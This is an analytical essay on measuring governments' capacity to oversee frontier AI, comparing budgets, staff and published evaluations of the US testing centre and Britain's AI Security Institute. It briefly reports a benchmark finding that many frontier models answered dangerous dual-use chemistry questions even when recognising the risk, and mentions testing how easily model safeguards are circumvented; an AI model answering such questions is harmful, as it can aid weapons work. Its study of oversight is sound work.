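# Input and output indicators of state capacity to govern frontier AI

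## What resources and results can show about a state's capacity

State capacity is a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to carry out its decisions. Political scientists use the idea to explain why two countries can pass the same law but only one collects the tax or inspects the factory. In the 2020s the idea became relevant to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The US Commerce Department now runs a centre that tests such models, Britain has an AI Security Institute, and the European Commission has an AI Office that supervises the companies providing them. People who write AI policy or forecast how governments will cope with stronger models need a way to judge what these bodies can do.

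Nobody can observe a state's capacity directly, so it has to be inferred from indicators. Input indicators measure an authority's resources, such as its budget, headcount and compute (the processing power it can use to run and test models). Output indicators measure the work it completes, such as evaluations finished, rules enforced or incidents investigated. An authority can look strong on one kind and weak on the other, and political scientists have argued for over a decade about which kind to trust more.

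### The terms, in one imaginary office

The inputs of a government office that tests AI models might be a budget, 60 staff and some rented chips. The staff write test questions, try to get a model to help with a cyberattack, and debate what the answers mean. The office's outputs are finished evaluations, warnings to developers and, where the law allows, fines. The outcome is the change the work aims to bring about, such as fewer harmful incidents.

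Aid agencies use the same chain. The OECD guide *Managing for sustainable development results* runs from inputs through activities, outputs and outcomes to long-term impacts. In the guide, organisations have full control over everything up to outputs and partial control over outcomes. That is about right for an agency that decides for itself how many wells to dig, but it fits a regulator badly, because a regulator's outputs also depend on what firms do. The testing office cannot evaluate a model that no developer will hand over, and it cannot fine firms that obey the rules. The guide's view of outcomes is easier to accept. According to OECD working definitions from 2000, governments usually lack complete control over outcomes because outside influences affect the same goal and the policy itself may be poor.

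Formal powers are what the law allows an authority to do, whether or not it does it. An office might have a legal right to demand access to any model and never use it, so a long list of powers is little evidence of capacity. A missing power can matter a great deal, though. Without the right to compel access, even an office with 600 staff can examine a model only if the developer agrees.

An output count also has to be compared with a total. Ten evaluations in a year is nearly complete coverage if developers released twelve frontier models, but a small sample if they released eighty.

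Getting from any of these figures to capacity takes an inference, and Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan’s Latent Dimensions*, make theirs explicit. They treat capacity as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody measures but that leaves traces in things people do measure. In its simplest form their model is

x = c + λy + ε

where y is a country's hidden capacity in a given year, x is an indicator such as tax revenue as a share of GDP, c is a constant, λ is how strongly the indicator moves with capacity, and ε is everything else that moves it. They fed in 21 indicators for up to 163 countries a year between 1960 and 2015. Some are plain inputs (police officers per thousand people, military spending), some reflect things a state has managed to do (how often it holds a census), and some are expert ratings. Hanson and Sigman had reasons to think that the power to tax, the power to coerce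 and the power to administer were three separate dimensions. Only the version of the model with a single dimension converged consistently.

The main concern is the error term, ε. Much of the error averages out over 8,254 country-years, usually with a dozen indicators for each, but not over a handful of AI offices, all of them young. For those offices, an observer has to work out case by case what besides capacity has affected an indicator.

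### Why one count can fit opposite regulators

Changes in an output count mostly reflect how much work arises and whether the people in charge want it done, rather than capacity. For example, Brookings' *Why is bank enforcement declining* explains that a public enforcement action appears only when a bank breaks a rule, someone catches it, and the regulator chooses a formal public step over a quieter one. Counts can therefore rise during a period of deregulation if banks break the remaining rules more often or supervisors check compliance with them more closely.

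A small calculation makes the problem precise. The numbers are an illustration and describe no real regulator. Suppose 100 firms are subject to a rule, and each either breaks it once in a year or obeys. The office detects a share p of violations. Firms know p and respond to it, so that the number of violations is 100 × (1 − p): if the office catches nobody, everyone cheats, and if it catches everybody, no one does. The number of cases is then

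cases = 100 × (1 − p) × p

If the office detects 20% of violations, 80 firms break the rule and the office brings 16 cases. At 50%, 50 firms break it and the office brings 25 cases. At 80%, 20 firms break it and the office again brings 16. A detection rate of p gives the same number of cases as a rate of 1 − p, so an observer cannot tell a weak office from a strong one by the number of cases alone.

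Trends mislead in the same way. If an office improves steadily from 20% to 80%, its cases rise from 16 to 25 and then fall back to 16, so its case count drops throughout the second half of the improvement. The legal scholars Howell Jackson and Mark Roe measured budgets and staff when comparing securities regulators across countries, partly because enforcement counts are ambiguous in this way.

Weak political will can also produce 16 cases. Suppose the office detects 80% of violations but acts on only one in four of those, and firms again know this. The chance of facing a case is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%. So 80 firms break the rule, the office detects 64 of them, and it brings 16 cases.

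| Imaginary office | Share of violations detected | Share of detected violations pursued | Firms breaking the rule | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | all | 80 | 16 |
| Middling | 50% | all | 50 | 25 |
| Strong | 80% | all | 20 | 16 |
| Strong but unwilling | 80% | one in four | 80 | 16 |

The result assumes that firms respond to the risk of being caught. If 50 firms broke the rule whatever the office did, detection rates of 20%, 50% and 80% would give 10, 25 and 40 cases, and the count would closely track the office's strength. The arithmetic also ignores workload, since staff who face 80 violations have less time for each than staff who face 20. If the office inspected firms at random to estimate how many break the rule, it could tell 16 cases out of 80 violations from 16 out of 20. It would still need to know how many violations it had detected but not pursued.

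Governments commonly choose not to enforce laws that they could enforce. *Voting for Forbearance* (Holland 2015) calls this leniency forbearance when the government has the capacity to enforce the law, deliberately chooses not to, and can reverse that choice at any time. In Holland's American example, President Obama suspended the deportation of young undocumented immigrants in 2012, although the immigration authorities had the money and agents to deport them and the law required it. Anyone who judged capacity by deportation figures for that group would have wrongly concluded that the American state had suddenly become weaker.

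Holland's main cases are squatting and street vending in Latin America, where leniency can win votes. In a survey experiment in Bogotá, 60% of poor voters thought a candidate who promised not to enforce the law served their interests, compared with 25% for a candidate who planned to enforce it. In a related article, *Forbearance*, Holland develops methods for distinguishing governments that are unable to enforce the law from those that are unwilling.

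Inputs can also be misleading measures of state capacity. *Voting for Forbearance* notes in a footnote that governments can deliberately withhold resources from an agency so that it will not enforce the rules. A small budget and a small number of cases may then reflect the same political choice, so they are not necessarily independent evidence of weakness. States with equal capabilities can also carry different regulatory loads. A testing office in a country with five frontier developers has a different job from an identically staffed office in a country with none.

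### Fukuyama's case against outputs

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama makes the best-known argument for keeping outputs out of the measurement altogether. *What Is Governance?* (Fukuyama, 2013) defines governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not the government is democratic, which is close to what others call state capacity. Fukuyama deliberately excludes the government's goals from this definition. For example, few people would call the US military a low-quality organisation because they opposed the invasion of Iraq.

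He sorts the measures into four groups. Procedural measures cover a bureaucracy's formal structure and rules, and go back to Max Weber's list of the features of modern administration, such as a clear hierarchy and selection on technical qualifications. Capacity measures cover resources and the professionalism of the staff. Output measures cover what the government produces. Autonomy measures cover an agency's freedom to decide how to carry out its mandate without detailed political direction. For the testing office, these would include whether it hires on merit, what money and expertise it has, how many evaluations it finishes, and whether a minister can tell it which tests to run.

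He considers procedures alone insufficient, because a merit-based, impersonal bureaucracy can still be very bad at getting things done. He rejects outputs outright, on three grounds.

The most important problem with judging a state's capacity by its results is that society helps produce them. The Coleman Report, a large study of American schools in the 1960s, showed that pupils' performance depended much more on family and friends than on what the public sector put into education. Fukuyama also draws on the political scientist Joel Migdal, who held that a government's power to regulate depends on the ratio between its own capacity and the organisation of the society it faces. Two states with equal regulatory capacity can get different results because firms or clans in one are better organised to resist.

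He adds that public services are hard to measure. Test scores are a contested measure of education and push teachers to teach to the test, and the time a court takes to reach trial does not measure the quality of its justice. The testing office would face this problem immediately. If its funders rewarded the number of evaluations, it would gain more from running forty shallow ones than five deep ones.

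Finally, results have to be judged together with the methods that produced them. A police state may hold down street crime through mass arrests and torture, and most believers in liberal democracy would accept somewhat more crime to avoid those methods. Even an observer with no moral view of torture would want to know that the police used it before rating them.

Fukuyama prefers to leave output as "a dependent variable to be explained by state quality", meaning that measures of capacity should help explain output but not include it. He also rejects efficiency scores, because they divide results by resources and so carry over every fault in the results.

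Most of what Fukuyama calls outputs, such as literacy, health and test scores, are outcomes in the OECD's chain, and he switches to the word "outcome" himself when giving his third reason. His strongest objection therefore applies most to outcomes. The number of AI-enabled cyberattacks in a country, for example, depends on criminals, on how well hospitals and banks protect themselves, and on models built abroad, so a testing office can influence only a small part of it. The number of evaluations the office finishes depends much more on its own effort. Migdal's point still applies, because developers can refuse or delay access, but an observer can check this by asking how many models the office requested and how many it got.

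### His doubts about resources

Fukuyama is almost as critical of the most common resource measure, the share of national income that a government collects in tax, because actual taxation differs from potential taxation. The United States collected far more during the two world wars than in peacetime, which showed that it could have done so all along. The peacetime level reflects what Americans want their government to do. Hanson and Sigman make the same point about high-capacity states in general. Similarly, a rich country's small budget for testing AI is weak evidence about what it could do in an emergency and rather better evidence about its current priorities.

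Money can also be wasted through poor administration or corruption. As a counterexample, Fukuyama cites Judith Tendler's account of a poor, under-resourced state in north-east Brazil that still governed very well, and he concludes that organisational culture matters alongside resources. Some governments get most of their revenue from oil, minerals or foreign aid, which they can receive without the administrative system that an income tax requires.

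The Brazilian case supports the use of results more than Fukuyama acknowledges. Nobody could have identified that state as well governed from its budget, only from what it achieved. Anyone who refused on principle to consider results would have had to classify it as weak. The evidence against relying on resources is therefore itself evidence about results.

His remedy is to look at the quality of staff as well as the amount of money. He argues that central banks in developing countries are far better run than before the debt crises of the 1980s, partly because they employ more professional people. He also wants figures for each agency, since a national average hides what Brazilians call islands of excellence. One research team had built capacity measures for more than 300 Brazilian federal agencies. Likewise, a country's general score for government effectiveness will not show whether its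 AI office has anyone who can run a difficult evaluation.

Capacity in this wider sense does not cover how free staff are to use their skills, so Fukuyama pairs it with autonomy. Political leaders give every agency its mandate, and the more numerous and detailed their instructions, the less autonomy the agency has. In his view, Amtrak, the American passenger railway, could run at a profit if Congress did not require it to serve thinly populated rural areas. But full autonomy is dangerous too. In Imperial Germany before the First World War and in Japan before the Second, excellent and highly autonomous militaries took control of foreign policy from politicians. Fukuyama suggests that the quality of government rises with autonomy up to a point and then falls.

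That point depends on capacity. Expert staff can use discretion well, and tight rules waste their expertise. Incompetent or corrupt staff need tight rules, because discretion gives them more power to abuse. So Fukuyama expects quality to come from capacity and discretion together, not from either alone. If the testing office had 60 excellent engineers but a minister had to approve each test and publication, its inputs would look identical to those of an office where the same engineers could work without that approval. The difference would show only in what each office finished and when.

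Pairing capacity with autonomy is difficult because autonomy is even harder to measure, as Fukuyama admits. In expert surveys, people rate something that no one has defined well. The share of political appointees is an objective measure, but it doesn't capture cases where leaders obstruct an agency with contradictory orders without interfering in its hiring. Fukuyama gives no data that would test the pairing. The curves in the paper are hypotheses, as are the positions on them that he assigns to the United States, China and Nigeria.

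### The reply from results

The first responses to Fukuyama were mostly hostile. In March 2013, Voeten, a political scientist at Georgetown University, linked to comments by nine scholars and picked out two recurring complaints: that Fukuyama ignores governance by private actors, and that he starts without a standard of good governance. The first complaint has some merit for AI, because companies test their own models and a government office may mostly be checking their work.

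Robert Rotberg, who built an index of African governance, defended the measures that Fukuyama had rejected. His article in The Conversation, *Measuring ‘governance’ to improve lives*, defines governance as "the performance of governments and the delivery of services by governments". On this definition, an index should measure what citizens receive, and budgets are irrelevant. His index divides performance into five bundles: security and safety; the rule of law and transparency; political participation and human rights; economic opportunity; and human development, which covers health and education. The bundles contain 57 subcategories. The index uses homicide figures as a proxy for safety and life expectancy as a proxy for health.

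Rotberg's definition settles the dispute only by stipulation, but his two other arguments are better. He argues that hard numbers are better than expert opinions, because the choice of experts can bias the result, and better than polls, because their results depend on the questions. He also says that results help with diagnosis. In his scoring, the main weakness is press freedom in Rwanda, schooling in Niger, and corruption in Nigeria and Kenya, which is easier for a donor to use than an overall rank.

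All of this supports looking at results, but it doesn't show that the government caused them. Life expectancy depends on income, diet and disease as well as on government policy, and Rotberg himself calls Singapore wealthy and stable when he compares it with Indonesia. Hanson and Sigman avoid using school enrolment and infant mortality to measure capacity because both closely follow economic development, and because a state may have put its effort elsewhere. An AI office assessed Rotberg's way would get credit for a year without incidents even if it had done nothing to prevent them, and blame for an attack carried out with a model it had no legal power to examine.

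Jordan Holt and Nick Manning addressed that gap in the World Bank's *How can we measure state capacity?* (2014). They describe two camps, with Rotberg and Craig Boardman favoring results, and they place the Bank's public sector unit firmly with Fukuyama. They reason that judging an output requires knowing how much it added to the outcome beyond what would have happened without it, which is notoriously hard to establish in public policy. Suppose the testing office reports a dangerous flaw and the developer delays the release by a month. The value of the report depends on whether the developer would have found the flaw and waited anyway, which outsiders can rarely find out.

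Holt and Manning propose measuring what the bodies at the centre of government do, which is to handle money, hiring and policy, rather than the work of downstream bodies that run schools or regulate food safety. Their project had collected about 100 indicators on procurement, tax, public finance, the civil service and public information. The indicators had to be behavioural, meaning that they capture how an institution functions rather than what its rules look like. They give the example of legal limits on deficits or debt, a popular reform that has at best a marginal effect on how governments behave.

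This makes them unusual members of Fukuyama's camp. Behavioural indicators record how an agency acts, rather than its budget or its final results. For the testing office, they would include the number of days between receiving a model and finishing its evaluation, or how often the findings reach the developer before release. These figures depend less on luck and the rest of society than an incident rate does, and they are harder to improve by spending money than headcount is.

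It is difficult to know which conduct matters. Holt and Manning require an indicator to be "action-worthy", because many reforms of central agencies have changed how officials behave with little or no evidence that the change did any good. The only way to apply that requirement is to look at services and outcomes, so they too need results to choose and check their indicators, even though they do not want to grade a state by its results. In *An ends-means approach to looking at governance* (2014), the economist Matt Andrews makes working back from ends his method. He starts with what governments do, then asks what it takes to produce it, and considers means only in connection with some end.

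Much of this disagreement can be tested against evidence. An indicator has predictive validity if its value today forecasts later performance. Fukuyama's dependent variable needs this kind of test, in which researchers record the budget, staff and autonomy of many agencies at one date, measure what the agencies achieved years later, and check whether the early figures predicted those results. Researchers can test outputs the same way, by checking whether agencies that finish more inspections or cases now cope better with the next crisis. AI offices are too new to supply the later data, but securities, drug, pollution and health authorities have decades of it.

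## The US testing centre: a small budget and unpublished work

The US Commerce Department's testing centre opened in 2023, so it has a budget history and a small publication record to compare. Originally called the AI Safety Institute, it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. AI companies let the centre test their models under voluntary agreements. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither those companies nor other federal agencies are legally required to act on its findings.

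### A budget of $10 million, or $15 million

Congress gave the centre at most $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. The wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ provided "no less than" $55 million for NIST's work on AI, of which "up to" $10 million was for the centre. The centre received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

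Estimates that put the centre's budget at about $15 million include borrowed money. The Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the federal government, lent the centre $10 million over fiscal 2025 and 2026, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, counts half of it in each year. The loan was mainly for building evaluation tools and testing models, a narrower purpose than the centre's present mandate, but the institute includes it because the centre has to do that work anyway.

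The choice of budget figure affects international comparisons. The Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026) uses $10 million, which is about one-eighth of the British counterpart's budget. Transformer uses $15 million and gets a little over one-sixth. The loan covered only those two years. Unless something has replaced it, the centre's resources shrank by a third in October 2026 without a vote to cut them.

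For fiscal 2027 the Trump administration requested much more for the centre, but its officials have given two figures. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives $27 million, an increase of $16.053 million on a base of $11 million. *NIST Budget Update*, a slide presentation by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), gives $28 million, an increase of $17.0 million on the same base. The slides probably attribute to the centre the whole proposed increase in NIST's AI budget, which would rise by $17.0 million, from $56 million to $73 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) splits that increase into $16.053 million for the centre and $0.947 million of general adjustments to the AI budget, so $27 million is the better figure.

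Congress has not yet set the centre's 2027 budget. The University of Washington reported that the House Appropriations Committee adopted its 2027 bill by 32 votes to 28. The Senate committee's version has $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole, and the summary from the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, does not list the centre separately. A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December, and funding levels were still unsettled in late November, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgaps usually hold spending near the previous year's level, so the centre's budget is presumably still about $10 million.

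A separate bill would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, though appropriators would still have to provide the money. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, admitting that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed. Transformer traces the $20 million to a ceiling set by House appropriators, so the figure is a procedural limit rather than an estimate of what the work would cost.

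There is no reliable public figure for the centre's staff. NIST lists 93 posts for AI in 2026, but they cover all of its AI work, including research outside the centre, so the figure overstates the centre's headcount, perhaps by a lot. The 2027 request would add 34 posts, mostly for AI scientists and engineers, with two for senior specialists in offensive cyber operations. Because of late hiring, NIST expects the new posts to provide the equivalent of 25 full-time staff in the first year.

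Numbers also don't measure the quality of the staff, which Fukuyama thought mattered as much as money. Transformer reports that the centre is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. A headcount would count its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, the same as any other employee, though he used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

### What the work would cost

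The Institute for Progress has tried to answer Obernolte's question by listing the jobs that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the commerce secretary had given the centre, and estimating how many people each would take. It talked to members of leading evaluation organisations and compared its estimates with staffing at similar bodies, including Britain's AISI.

They estimate that a centre equipped to do everything on the list would spend $24.6 million a year on developing evaluations and standards. Monitoring the field and running the evaluations would cost $13.7 million. Sharing findings, working on international standards and coordinating with industry would cost $10.2 million, and bringing AI experts into government would cost $3.5 million. The four groups of tasks total $52.0 million.

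These sums assume that each technical post costs about $350,000 a year. The analysts start with a salary of $195,200, the top step of the highest ordinary federal grade in Washington. They multiply it by 1.8 because NIST's accounts show that the agency spends roughly 80 cents on internal operations for every dollar of salary. They use the same salary for everyone and acknowledge that this overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior technical staff.

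They then add one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, and 10% for other overheads. Contracts and grants come to 10% of the resulting sum and compute to 8%. In symbols, if P is the cost of all staff at the $350,000 rate,

total = P × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) = 1.298 × P

The Institute for Progress puts the total at up to $84 million for the full version and $26 million for a limited one. Running the formula backwards gives a rough idea of the staff each version implies. The other figures in the table are calculated from the institute's published percentages.

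| | Limited centre | Equipped centre |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at about $350,000 each | $20.0 million | $64.7 million |
| Other overheads | $2.0 million | $6.5 million |
| Contracts and grants | $2.2 million | $7.1 million |
| Compute | $1.8 million | $5.7 million |
| Total | $26 million | $84 million |
| Implied number of staff | about 57 | about 185 |

An estimate built up from the tasks is slightly lower. If the $52.0 million pays only for staff, it covers about 149 people, or 165 to 175 with support workers. Other costs bring the total to between $75 million and $79 million, a little below the maximum of $84 million. The larger version therefore implies between 165 and 185 people.

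The cost per post looks reasonable. NIST wants $16.053 million for 34 new posts, or about $472,000 each including everything they need. The think tank's equivalent figure is about $454,000. At $454,000 each, $10 million would pay for about 22 people and $15 million for about 33, although these are guesses based on cost rather than a staff list.

An office can have money for a post and still fail to fill it if the salary is too low. The best-paid posts in NIST's request pay $169,279, well below what the think tank assumed. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in the private sector.

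The limited version would run core tests on new American and foreign models for the gravest risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It would have little capacity to guide intelligence gathering on foreign AI or to protect American developers' secrets. The full version would test more widely and more often. The administration's request for $27 million is close to the cost of the limited version. But NIST prepared the request before Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks on their own.

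These figures estimate what the tasks require. The analysts did not test whether money produces results, for example by checking whether better-funded testing offices finish more evaluations. Comparing their staffing estimates with AISI's checks one input against another. The compute figure is probably the weakest, because it is a fixed share of the staff bill, while the cost of running tests depends on the number of models and how hard each one is to test. The think tank is also not neutral about the conclusion, since it signed an April 2026 letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), urging Congress to increase the centre's funding.

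### Evaluations that nobody outside can read

NIST promises to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 if Congress grants its requested $16 million increase, and four if it does not. By 2029 the figures are twelve and five. The four extra reports in 2027 would cost about $4 million each, although the money would also pay for other work. Because these are targets in a request for funds, they show what NIST was willing to promise but are weak evidence of what the increase would achieve.

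NIST sent its request to Congress in April 2026. By June the administration had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing, so the choice of measure turned out badly.

Before then the centre had published detailed assessments of Chinese models. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, cites two examples in a letter to the White House. One, from September 2025, found shortcomings and security risks in DeepSeek's models. The other, from 1 May 2026, covered DeepSeek V4 Pro.

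The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that the White House was reining in the centre. Budd wrote on 26 June asking officials to let it publish "to the extent possible", arguing that published findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He did not suggest that the centre had stopped working. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the centre was still not publishing its research, according to ABC News.

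Testing may continue after publication stops, because the number of published reports depends on both how many evaluations are finished and what share officials release. In an invented example, an office finishes eight evaluations one year and releases half of them, then finishes twelve the next year and releases none. Its published output drops from four to zero while its work grows by half. The "strong but unwilling" enforcement office in the earlier arithmetic had the same problem, except that here someone outside the office may have decided not to publish.

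Some evidence suggests that the centre kept working. Two people familiar with it told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models and doing research. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre. The questions concern knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

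A count of the centre's own publications would leave out DualChem because Scale published it, and the centre's budget would not include whatever Scale spent on it. The project began with an agreement signed in February 2025, so it is better evidence of the partnership's work over 20 months than of the centre's pace since June.

The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about the testing of their new models give a better reason to doubt the centre's output than its missing reports do. Transformer found that the documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credited the British institute with discovering several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. A ban on the centre's own reports would not obviously keep its findings out of a company's document. The companies may have agreed to keep the findings private, or the centre may have passed them only to other agencies, but the simplest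 explanation is that the British testers found more.

Some evaluation work may also have moved to other agencies. An executive order of 2 June required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyber operations. Under the order, the head of the NSA decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. If those agencies now do more of the testing, the federal government's capacity could be growing even though the centre's public record looks empty, and outsiders have no good way to check this.

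The missing reports are still a loss, because a hospital choosing an AI model cannot use an evaluation it is not allowed to read, and researchers cannot check the method. Whatever its staff have been doing, the centre's output for the public has fallen almost to nothing since June. The count of published reports is weak evidence of how well the centre informs the government.

### Directors and a new line to the White House

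The centre's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026 while its appropriation stayed at $10 million. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as director. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall took over but resigned after a few months. In early November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST, which has more than 2,500 staff, was also acting as the centre's director.

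Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to also report to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously and described the arrangement as informal, so few details are available. Critics cited in the ABC News story fear that politicians could soften or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

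The centre's autonomy has changed, and Fukuyama wanted observers to measure autonomy alongside resources. A budget table would show no difference between October and November. A count of finished evaluations might not either, since staff can complete the same number of tests whether or not someone in the White House edits the conclusions. To measure autonomy, an observer would have to know who chose the models, who could change a report and who could block it.

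Losing a director can affect future work without appearing in this year's figures. Candidates for a senior post may decline because of what happened to Burns, and a company may hesitate to share secrets with an office whose leadership could change within the week. There is no direct evidence yet that either has happened, but Kratsios's account of the centre's recruiting difficulties suggests that it would struggle to replace candidates who were put off.

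### Forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic take its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, off the market. It used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology out of the wrong hands abroad. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the order to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July, 19 days later.

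The US testing centre has a budget of $10 million and relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Judged by the centre alone, the United States appears able only to request access to a model. In June, the government showed that it could also shut one down. That power came from existing law and the willingness of the president's officials to use it, neither of which is reflected in the centre's budget.

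Someone who also counted the budget of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security might have been less surprised. The bureau administers export controls and had $235 million in fiscal 2026, according to MeriTalk, more than 23 times the centre's appropriation. The administration asked for another $215 million for 2027. But the bureau's budget also covers semiconductors, investigations and much else, and it was large before anyone used it against an American chatbot. Someone looking at it could have concluded that the department was able to enforce an order, but would have had little reason to expect one.

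The centre played a minor part in the withdrawal. It seems to have tested the model days beforehand, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities. But Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among people the president listens to, including the chief of staff, the treasury secretary and several business leaders. The withdrawal is therefore good evidence that the government can coerce a developer, but it does little to show that the government's own testing guides when it does so.

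## The UK institute: counting evaluations and paying for compute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes much more about its work than its American counterpart, so it is a better case for examining what can be learned from a count of evaluations. AISI says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public compute. The budget figure is out of date, the staff figure is too imprecise to track growth, and the compute figure is the value of machines that AISI shares with other researchers.

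### Budget, staff and shared supercomputers

The £66 million was AISI's budget for the financial year that ended in March 2026. Its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), planned to cut that by 9%. In its research spending plans, DSIT (2025) allotted AISI £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in all, "to maintain current operations". DSIT warned that its figures were a guide and might not match its final spending.

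Within a year the government had changed its mind and promised AISI an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but the entry doesn't specify the years. Spread evenly over the last three years of DSIT's plan, the money would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million, while spending it all in one year would triple that year's budget.

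The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, from May 2026, gives a much larger figure for AISI's backing, £360 million (about $480 million), and compares it with the $10 million that the US centre would receive in a year. That is a ratio of 48 to one, but the British sum must cover several years, since no annual budget comes near it. An annual budget of £60 million is $80 million at the newspaper's exchange rate, which makes the ratio of annual funding eight to one.

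The staff figure agrees with the department's annual report (DSIT, 2026), which also puts AISI at over 100 technical staff. In May 2024 AISI had just over 30, so the team has at least tripled. But AISI still gave the figure as "over 100" on its homepage in November 2026, while adding that it was "scaling quickly", so the team could have had 101 people or 180. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in total, which leaves little room for the policy and operations teams that AISI lists separately.

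AISI staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), more than the maximum of $169,279 that NIST offers for its proposed posts. Some of AISI's recruits turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

The £1.5 billion of compute refers to the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers, and to a programme for a larger machine. Official commitments support a figure of that size. DSIT reports £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold, and in the 2025 spending review the government pledged up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. But these commitments are for machines that will serve the whole country, and the government described the Edinburgh one as serving scientists at all British universities. Priority access puts AISI ahead of other users, but measuring how much compute it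 uses would require a figure such as processor hours per year, which its self-description does not include.

The supercomputers are also less useful for testing than their price suggests, because they cannot run a closed model such as Claude or GPT-5.5 unless the developer hands over the model itself. AISI normally has to test such models on computers that the developer controls, so its capacity to test them depends on how much use of the models it can buy or negotiate.

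### More than 30 models tested

According to DSIT, AISI tested more than 30 of the most advanced models between its launch in 2023 and July 2026. The department does not say how many such models developers released in that time, so readers cannot calculate from this count what share AISI tested.

It doesn't define a test either. AISI examines models before and after release. It measures whether they can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, how well they work without supervision, how easily people can get around their safeguards, and whether they behave as intended. A model that went through all of these tests adds one to the total, and as far as outsiders can tell, so does a model that went through only one. Different versions of a model also complicate the count. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a paper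 by AISI's researchers, mentions that AISI tested two snapshots of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and lists GPT-5.2 and its programming variant, GPT-5.2 Codex, as separate models.

The number of published results depends on the rule for counting them. Up to late October 2026, AISI had posted six evaluations devoted to a single named model:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024
- Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 (jointly with the US centre) and GPT-6 Astra in 2026

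Two more posts cover three Claude models and two Chinese ones, bringing the total to eleven models. McFadyen and colleagues report results for twelve models, nine of which are not among those eleven, which raises the total to 20. Under the strictest of these rules, nothing AISI published in 2025 counts, although its researchers were clearly active that year. The New York Times reports that AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

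Even a complete list would include evaluations that took very different amounts of work. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the cyber evaluation of GPT-5.5 used 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, plus simulated attacks on whole networks. In another exercise, AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, for 122 runs in total. That exercise could count as one evaluation, as seven if each model is counted separately, as fourteen if each model is counted once per network, or as 122 if every run is counted.

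To find out whether a chatbot helps novices do laboratory work, researchers have to recruit novices, train them in safety and watch them at the bench, which can take months. An automated quiz on the same biology can finish in an afternoon, but it provides much weaker evidence of what a novice could do. The study and the quiz each count as one evaluation.

### How the token budget changes the result

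Two runs of the same test on the same model can also differ in value, depending on how long the model is allowed to work. AISI studied this in *More compute, more capability*, a briefing that MLex covered on 3 July in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The briefing concerns agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps on their own. To limit the cost of a test, evaluators normally stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

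Instead of scoring each model at one cap, AISI's researchers let it run far longer and recorded when each success came. For tasks that a model either solves or doesn't, the score at a budget of t tokens is

S(t) = attempts that succeeded within t tokens ÷ all attempts

If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the reported score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

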